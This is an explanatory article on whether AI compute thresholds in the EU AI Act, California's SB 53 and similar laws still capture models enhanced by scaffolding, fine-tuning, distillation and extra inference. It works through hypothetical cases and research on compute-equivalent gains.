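# Can AI capability thresholds survive scaffolding, fine-tuning and other add-ons?

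## What does an AI threshold count, and what can be added later?

An AI threshold is a legal cutoff that determines which AI models bring extra duties for the companies behind them, such as safety tests, incident reports or notice to a regulator. Models below the cutoff are mostly exempt from these duties. Most such laws base the cutoff on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model. The European Union's AI Act has a cutoff at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's SB 53 has one at 10^26.

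An add-on is anything applied to a model after its main training that makes it more capable. Developers and customers can give the model tools, run it for longer, train it further, or teach it with a stronger model's answers. Some of these add-ons contribute nothing to the legal count, and others contribute very little.

### From training to use

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. The code breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through layers of calculation and predicts the next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

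Most of this happens in pre-training, where the model works through trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It yields a "base model" with broad knowledge and little sense of how to be useful. Later training, or post-training, supplies that. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a chosen set of examples, say radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts; for mathematics or code, an automatic check can supply the reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science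 officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

After that the weights stay fixed, and each use of the model is called inference. Many recent models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation per question. Most people use a model such as GPT-5 through a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and carry out a plan. A model that pursues a goal this way over many steps is called an agent.

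### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which engineers use to rate chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that speed, one chip would take roughly 53,000 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

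Chips never do run at full speed for long, so one way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the chips really achieve. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest 30% for that share when the model is a large language model. They also describe a second way, which counts operations from the model's design. For language models it boils down to a short formula:

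training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. To make a guess, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how every weight should change takes about four more. The true multiplier varies with the model's design, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8. This error matters little when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, unless a model is very close to one.

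Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The sum is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7×10^13, or about 1.02×10^25 FLOP, a hair above the European line. With the tokens held at 17 trillion, the other lines are easy to place:

| Parameters at work on each token | Training compute | What lies there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 10^23 FLOP | European guideline for a "general-purpose" model |
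| 13 billion | about 1.3×10^24 FLOP | Trinity Large, an open model |
| 100 billion | about 10^25 FLOP | European line for the heavier duties |
| 1 trillion | about 10^26 FLOP | California's line |

The first row agrees with the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes 10^23 as typical for a one-billion-parameter model with a large dataset. The second row comes from *UberWeb* (2026). Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, and by convention the formula counts only the active part. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4×10^25, well over the European threshold. Developers already use this formula for compliance. The technical report *Thomson* (2026), for example, applies the EU's version, again counting only active parameters, and puts the larger of its two models at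 4.6×10^23 FLOP.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter per token for reinforcement learning, instead of the usual six, because the model generates attempts and a reference copy evaluates them before the software updates the weights. Not all developers include reinforcement learning in their totals. *Limite 1B* (2026), the developers' paper on a small model, leaves it out of its compute figures, which it labels "an estimate, not a measured total", and notes that the stages behind other developers' figures differ from model to model. Two published totals may therefore measure different things, and a law that uses the term "training compute" without listing the stages leaves unclear which ones count.

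### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers needed a stand-in for danger that a regulator could check, and training compute had several advantages. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which more compute brings a lower prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to calculate. Most importantly, a developer can calculate it from the planned model size and amount of training data before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, so duties can start before the model reaches anyone.

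Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the case for compute thresholds at length in 2024. At the time, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and perhaps a handful of models were above 10^25. They called compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is only loosely related to prediction error, as prediction error is to ability and ability is to risk. They concluded that compute should serve as an "initial filter". The threshold would pick out models for a closer look, and tests of what those models can do would then determine which precautions to require.

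They had other arguments for the filter. Cloud companies could verify a developer's compute without seeing its trade secrets. They estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost around $70 million, ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold would exempt start-ups and academics. They also thought compute was hard to game. A developer might arrange a low score on a particular test without giving up much real ability, but with a given training method, cutting compute produces a weaker model.

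Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws were based on pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring every version would create too much paperwork. Heim and Koessler knew that enhancements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold, by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT rather than base models, and perhaps by adding a margin of about a factor of ten for enhancements not yet invented. They did not expect add-ons to let a model skip several generations.

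The claim that later training is too small to bother with no longer holds for the leading developers. In a joint newsletter post of 2025, the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind recalled that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. By the time they wrote, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. The *International AI Safety Report*, published early in 2026, increasingly attributes recent gains to post-training and to computation at the time of use. The worry about paperwork still applies, since many firms make small changes to models that somebody else trained. Epoch AI and its co-writers also thought compute could still help to show which models deserve scrutiny.

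### What people can add

The most useful way to sort add-ons is by whether they touch the weights.

Giving a model tools and agent software, running it for longer, and running copies of it as a team all leave its weights unchanged. With tools and agent software, the model writes a command, the scaffolding executes it (a web search or a code test, say), and the result goes back to the model as new text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works this way. Running the model for longer lets it reason at greater length, or make many attempts from which the software picks the best or most common answer. In a team, the copies split a job and check each other's work.

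None of this adds to the training total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model above would use about 2×10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, one fifty-millionth of its training compute. Over millions of users, running a model can take more compute than training it did, but that total reflects the model's popularity and is little guide to what it can do on one hard task.

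The division between training and use is not sharp. Tillman (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that models learn many of the best ways to use computation at run time through reinforcement learning, which prepares them to benefit from long reasoning or from working in a group. A customer who runs a model for longer is therefore relying partly on the developer's earlier training.

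Fine-tuning does change the weights. A variant that uses less compute freezes them and trains an adapter, a small set of new weights used alongside the old ones. Both methods add training compute to count, though often not much. If a firm fine-tunes the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, the formula gives 6×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original total.

Distillation leaves the strong model, called the teacher, unchanged. A second model, the student, is usually smaller and picks up part of the teacher's ability by training on its outputs. The student's training may take little compute, but much of what it learns depends on the compute that went into the teacher. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's run.

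The two groups also differ in who can use them. Changing the weights requires either a copy of them or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service, while any paying customer can write scaffolding. A law aimed at companies that train models can cover the first group, at least in principle, but the second may not involve those companies at all after the sale. Heim and Koessler drew a similar boundary, using "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them.

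### Evasion and drift

One reason a product can end up below a legal threshold is evasion, where a company arranges its work to stay outside the rule. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer whose existing model is under the threshold and who wants a better one. Training it from scratch would cross the threshold. Heavily fine-tuning the old model might give much the same result and, if the law leaves out fine-tuning, keep the developer under the threshold. Companies could also avoid the rule by splitting work between firms or renaming an activity. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore ask that any limit on companies' compute still work when the companies are willing to relabel what they do.

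The other reason is drift, which happens when the technology changes but the threshold doesn't. Heim and Koessler anticipated one form of this, in which better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. They called it "natural progress rather than active circumvention". In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

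Evasion and drift need different remedies. A rule against avoidance schemes, or a penalty for splitting a training run on purpose, might deter evasion. Neither would prevent drift, which involves no wrongdoing, so the legislature or regulator would have to move the threshold or measure something else. But evasion and drift are hard to tell apart from outside. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, and a developer that wanted to dodge a threshold would do the same thing. A definition that depends on motive would therefore be difficult to enforce, and a robust one has to work for both evasion and drift.

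### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate the difficulties. In each, "the line" is 10^26 FLOP. Europe's lower line would already cover the original models in cases A and B.

In Case A, a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and puts it inside the developer's own agent software, with tools and permission to work on one task for days. The training count stays at 6×10^25 FLOP however good the agent is. One company controls everything here, so the party to regulate is at least obvious.

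In Case B, a company downloads another firm's open model, which took 8×10^25 FLOP to train, and adds 3×10^25 FLOP of further training. The total is 1.1×10^26, which is above the threshold, but neither firm performed that many operations itself. The outcome depends on whether the law adds the two figures together and, if it does, which firm then owes the duties.

In Case C, a developer uses 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold, to train a model on the outputs of another model that is above that threshold. The student model is also below Europe's threshold. Its compute count is accurate but omits the teacher's training, the source of much of the student's ability. Including the teacher's training compute would put the student over the threshold, but it would also put every weak model that learned from a strong one over it.

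In Case D, a customer that has never trained a model rents one from a developer below the training-compute threshold and runs thousands of copies as a team, with some directing the work and others checking it. The developer may have no idea what the customer has built. Even if the team can do something dangerous that a single copy cannot, the threshold does not apply, because neither company has crossed it.

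## What do today's laws say about modified and extended models?

Whether any of the companies in these four cases has legal duties depends on a few short legal definitions. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States all started from training compute, but they differed on which operations count toward the total and what happens when one company builds on another's work.

### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act imposes its heavier duties only on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

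Under Article 51, a model belongs to the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption: a model above it counts as having these capabilities unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how officials intend to apply these articles, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it learns that the model will. With the notice, it can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with test scores showing that the model is much less capable than the leading ones. The developer bears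 the burden of proof and must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards to rebut the presumption, because in the Commission's view a model with strong safeguards still carries the risk. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

A model below the 10^25 compute line can still have high-impact capabilities, but its developer has no duty to notify anybody. The Commission lists only two triggers for a notice: crossing the compute line, and making a large enough modification to a model already in the category. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists the number of parameters,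 the size of the data set and the training compute among the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. Access to tools therefore affects a model's classification only if the Commission notices the model and decides to act.

The Act also contains a parameter count, in Recital 98 of its explanatory preamble. The recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, a wider category with lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. In practice the Commission uses its 10^23 FLOP guideline instead, because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens is above the guideline at 1.3×10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters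 and 3.3 trillion tokens is below it at 7.5×10^22.

### Which operations Europe counts

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute. Recital 111 lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights, or merges several models, must add the compute that produced those weights. Any further training by the same developer counts toward the model's total, even after release. For example, a model released at 9×10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its developer adds 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

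Developers can leave out the computation used for publicly available synthetic data, safety testing, exploratory experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores attempts during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the training of any parent model used as a teacher in distillation. The developer of the student model therefore counts the computation that generated the teacher's answers, but not the usually far larger amount that trained the teacher. A teacher with a trillion active parameters performs about 2×10^12 operations per token, so generating 100 billion tokens of teaching material would take 2×10^23 FLOP. Training that teacher may have taken 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much.

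### The one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the legal "provider" of the result, with its own duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It also conceded that few modifications currently reach a third.

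A modifier that passes this threshold on an ordinary model must document only its own changes and data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is also presumed to be one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. This can be much stricter than the ordinary test. For a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, the ordinary threshold would be 2.7×10^25 FLOP, eight times higher.

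The rule also leaves a gap around the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5×10^24, bringing the total to 1.05×10^25. The first company's own training stayed below the threshold. The second added only 31% of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicator it is not a provider. Neither would have to notify anyone. To close the gap, the Commission would have to designate the model or decide that the change was significant despite the percentage.

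It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, under which duties may also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system.

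The Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold without reopening the Act, through secondary legislation called a delegated act, and it describes doing so as a duty when technology makes it necessary. So far it has mostly deliberated. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported a plan to update the threshold, with France and Germany pressing for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities, and criteria for systemic risk among the things to set aside. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*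 (2026) lists the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but no change to the compute threshold.

A higher line would relieve the developers of middling models. It would also leave more room underneath for a model with good add-ons.

### The American line and an early attempt to cover add-ons

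The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. No model on the market had reached it then, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. The definition included models that did not yet perform well at dangerous tasks but that someone could easily modify to do so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

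The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, explicitly mentioned add-ons. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A further category, "covered model derivatives", included plain copies, copies with less fine-tuning, copies modified in other ways, and copies "combined with other software".

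The bill defined "post-training modification" broadly. Examples included giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. Before training began, the original developer would have needed a written protocol for assessing the risks of such changes, including the risk that someone might use a derivative to create another covered model.

The drafting had at least one odd result. The clause on copies with less fine-tuning applied only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it missed the cheap fine-tuning that is much more common. A bigger limit was that the bill applied only if the starting model was above the threshold. It covered software wrapped around such a model, but adding software to a model trained with 6×10^25 operations could not bring that model under the bill.

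### California's SB 53

The law that California did enact covers this subject much more briefly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer cannot stop counting when pre-training ends, as Heim and Koessler had advised in 2024.

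The statute has no clause on distillation or synthetic data. It mentions other software only in connection with harm. A developer's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The legislature therefore expected people to build things around these models but did not include those additions in the count.

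Every "frontier developer" must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Only they face the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

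California has no equivalent of Europe's designation power, and only the legislature can amend the law's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department took public comments until June 2026. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour something like a compute count over a test of ability. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

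### Whose compute counts in California?

SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that further trains another company's model counts as a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier *model* includes the computing power used in the original training run, so the two companies' totals seem to be added together. But the definition of a frontier *developer* refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold for a frontier model. If that means only the person's own computing power, a company could create a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

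Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute used to train that model, and thinks the statute "seems to say yes". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. The statute's text gives this reading decent support. Its definition of a developer refers to the specification for a model, which includes the original training run. The legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

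The narrower reading has support too. The words about what the person has used would add little if the compute used to train a model counted toward everyone who downloaded it, although the words may be there mainly to cover training runs still in progress. One of the legislature's stated aims was also to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The narrower reading seems slightly better grammatically, but a court could reasonably adopt either.

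Both readings have awkward results. Curl illustrates the broad one with Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open model Qwen. If Qwen exceeded the compute threshold and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer. Airbnb would also have difficulty checking whether Qwen exceeded the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed the model's training compute. On the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes a tool for lawyers, could fine-tune open models to near the frontier and face little oversight.

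### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, alongside a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost floor of $100 million. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the cost threshold for smaller models at $5 million. In March 2026, New York removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

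New York's amendments broadened the law by removing the $100 million cost floor. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach the floor, and more if computation became cheaper. The amended law applies from 10^26 operations whatever the cost. Removing the clause on distilled models narrowed the law, because a distilled model now has to reach 10^26 by itself.

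Illinois adopted the same threshold in SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the states that had enacted such laws by October 2026. The matching definitions give companies less to keep track of, but any gap in California's wording is likely to exist in the other two states' laws as well. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover companies that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on a single model.

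The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the House of Representatives, also matches California's threshold. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill uses 10^25. That lower threshold would cover cases A and B from the start, as the European one does, but the student in case C would still fall below it.

### The four cases under present law

**Case A** is the model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, which its developer runs inside its own agent software. In Europe, the agent software adds nothing to the count, but the model's training compute is already six times the threshold. The developer therefore has the heavier duties, which include assessing risks throughout the model's life. In California, the model falls 4×10^25 FLOP short of the threshold. The statute counts only computing used to train the model, and scaffolding involves almost none, so calling the agent software a "material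 modification" would not close the gap. The developer has no duties under SB 53, even if the agent can work unattended for days.

**Case B** is the open model of 8×10^25 FLOP to which a second company adds 3×10^25. Europe's question is whether the addition is more than a third of the original:

3×10^25 ÷ 8×10^25 = 37.5%

The addition exceeds one-third of the original compute, so the second company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. It would not have if it had used only 2.6×10^25 FLOP, or 32.5% of the original. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is enough to change the outcome here. If the original run actually took 10.4×10^25 FLOP, the addition would be only 29% of it. Either way, the first company has the heavier duties for its own model.

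California's question is about the sum:

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

The result is a frontier model. The first company is exempt on both the broad and narrow readings of SB 53, because the model it trained was below the threshold. On the broad reading, the second company is a frontier developer, and it has the full set of duties if its revenue is above $500 million. On the narrow reading, the second company is also exempt because it used only 3×10^25 operations, so neither company is responsible for the model.

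**Case C** is the student trained with 5×10^24 FLOP on a stronger model's outputs. If the teaching material was private, Europe adds the computation that generated it, perhaps the 2×10^23 FLOP of the earlier example, for a total of 5.2×10^24. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would have to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25. The student is still a general-purpose model with the lighter duties, but the Commission could designate it for the heavier ones if it matched the leading models' abilities.

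If the same developer made both models, the student might count as a version of the teacher and carry the same heavier duties. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life. However, the rule that leaves out a parent model's training compute suggests the opposite, and the guidelines do not settle the conflict.

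The student is far below California's threshold. The original version of New York's law might not have covered it either, since training the student would have cost about $3.5 million at the 2024 price. In California, the result could depend on how the developer made the student. If the developer cut down the teacher's weights, it would be modifying a "preceding foundation model", and the teacher's training run would count toward the threshold. If the student started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's answers, that run would not count, although the two methods might produce about equally capable models.

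Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and releasing only a student distilled from it. This would avoid only some of the law's duties. Training a teacher with more than 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer, and if it is a large one, its duties about internal use apply even to an unreleased teacher. But the released student needs no safety report. A company that distils somebody else's model has none of these duties.

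**Case D** is the customer that rents a model and runs thousands of copies as a team. Because it has done no training, it counts as using 0% of the original compute under Europe's one-third rule, even if running the team takes more computation than training the model did. If the rented model is between 10^25 and 10^26, its developer has the heavier European duties, which attach to the model and do not extend to the customer. The customer may be the provider of an AI *system*, for which the Act has separate rules, mostly tied to particular uses such as recruitment or policing. If the model is below 10^25, the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities or its access to tools, and the duties would again go to the developer. California's law covers neither company, because the developer has not trained a frontier model and the customer has done no training.

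## How much can tools and extra running time add to a model?

The agent software in Case A and the thousands of copies in Case D add nothing to the legal count. How much they add to a model's ability depends mostly on the task. Where software can check the answers, extra running time has sometimes improved results as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute would. On one medical test, about 600 times the usual running time raised scores by less than half a point.

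### How the add-ons work

Tools make up for things a language model does badly or can't do at all. A calculator handles arithmetic, a search engine supplies facts missing from the training data, and a command line lets the model run the code it writes and read the error messages.

Scaffolding can also make up for a model's limited memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the scaffolding saves notes to files and retrieves the ones that matter for the current step. In a long session, it may also replace the early part with the model's own summary, which engineers call compaction. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, kept a library of code that worked and built harder actions out of simpler ones.

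*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts the ways to use extra running time by their structure. A model can extend a single chain of reasoning, where each written step becomes input for the next and the model may detect its mistakes. The software can also collect many finished attempts and choose among them. Or it can score unfinished attempts and continue only the promising ones, much as a chess program drops bad lines of play.

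Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance that a model solves a problem at least once. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But something still has to identify a correct attempt. A program can do that for code that comes with tests, or for a proof in a formal language. For other problems, the checker is often another trained model, whose output is only a proxy for correctness.

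Teams of agents mix these methods, and the copies can build on each other's findings, whereas independent attempts all start from nothing.

### Converting gains into training compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on one may take far more ability than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the add-on. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the add-on would need to get the same score:

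compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the add-on is worth as much as five times the training compute.

One of their examples, now dated, used two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The smaller had between 6 and 7 billion parameters and the larger had 175 billion. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model used about 26 times as much training compute, in proportion to its parameters. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a copy of the smaller model as a "verifier" that rated solutions to mathematical word problems. The smaller model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the software submitted the one with the highest rating. This beat the larger model without a verifier, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about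 200 times as much computation as one from the smaller model alone, because it involved writing 100 solutions and rating them all.

A factor of 26 is larger than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. On tasks where it holds, a model trained with 4×10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26. But the gain varies by task. In the same survey, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use several tools, showed a gain of more than 20-fold on questions of fact and mathematics but no noticeable gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

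The unit is also hard to interpret, because a high figure can mean either that the add-on helps a lot or that extra training does little for that test. One estimate, for fine-tuning combined with a majority vote over many answers, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues conceded that some of their figures looked implausible. They ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have used tests that favored the technique. Their broader result is easier to trust. Most of the add-ons they surveyed improved results on some test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for a one-time cost below 1% of the cost of the original training.

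Agent software could also produce gains of this size. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 inside an agent called LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train. LATS explored up to eight steps, with five options at each step, and called the model twice per option, once to write and once to reflect, so it took up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the usual compute to run.

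### Trading training for running time

If running time can replace some training, a developer can choose how much of each to use. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and after that ability tends to level off. The trade-off extends further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

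In their illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP to answer a request. Using 10^14 FLOP instead, a thousand times as much, would at their rate make it perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times Europe's threshold and equal to California's, but the total counted for legal purposes would still be 10^24. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, is a real example of extra running compute substituting for training compute. Its 300-million-parameter version, given a million attempts at each problem, beat a version that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train but got only a thousand attempts.

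*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a similar rate, equating ten times more inference with 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. This looks optimistic for most tasks, since Ord also notes that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. The agreement between these two sources adds little evidence because both took their rates from the same 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, which is older than the first reasoning models.

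Newer data comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt to superintelligence development. It compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% using 111,000 tokens for the whole test. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or 14 times as many. (The post gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts imply 1.2.) The comparison is rough because it averages over different models and relies on outside estimates of training compute for most of the closed ones.

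Counting tokens also exaggerates how much extra computation the smaller models used. If the larger models were trained on the same amount of data as the smaller ones, they would have ten times as many parameters and need ten times as much computation per token. The smaller models would then have used only about 1.4 times as much computation on the test as the larger ones. If the larger models were also trained on more data, the ratio would be between 1.4 and 14.

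Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful because the models with more training scored higher at every token budget. This finding helps a regulator who wants to identify the most capable models, which is how Europe's definition of "high-impact capabilities" works. It is less help to a regulator worried about one dangerous ability, who needs to know whether a model below the threshold can reach that ability at any affordable budget, even if other models are stronger.

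*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek-R1, a real model that may fit this description. R1 took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported results of OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to reason at length, so the example doesn't show how much the extra running time contributed on its own.

### The same model in different agent software

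The easiest way to measure scaffolding gains is to keep the model fixed and change the software around it, which engineers often call a harness. The published differences vary widely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of software tasks depending on the harness. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it combines results from both models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from a public harness to one built by its developer, xAI.

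Some of these differences may be luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. Random variation alone could account for a difference of about two tasks.

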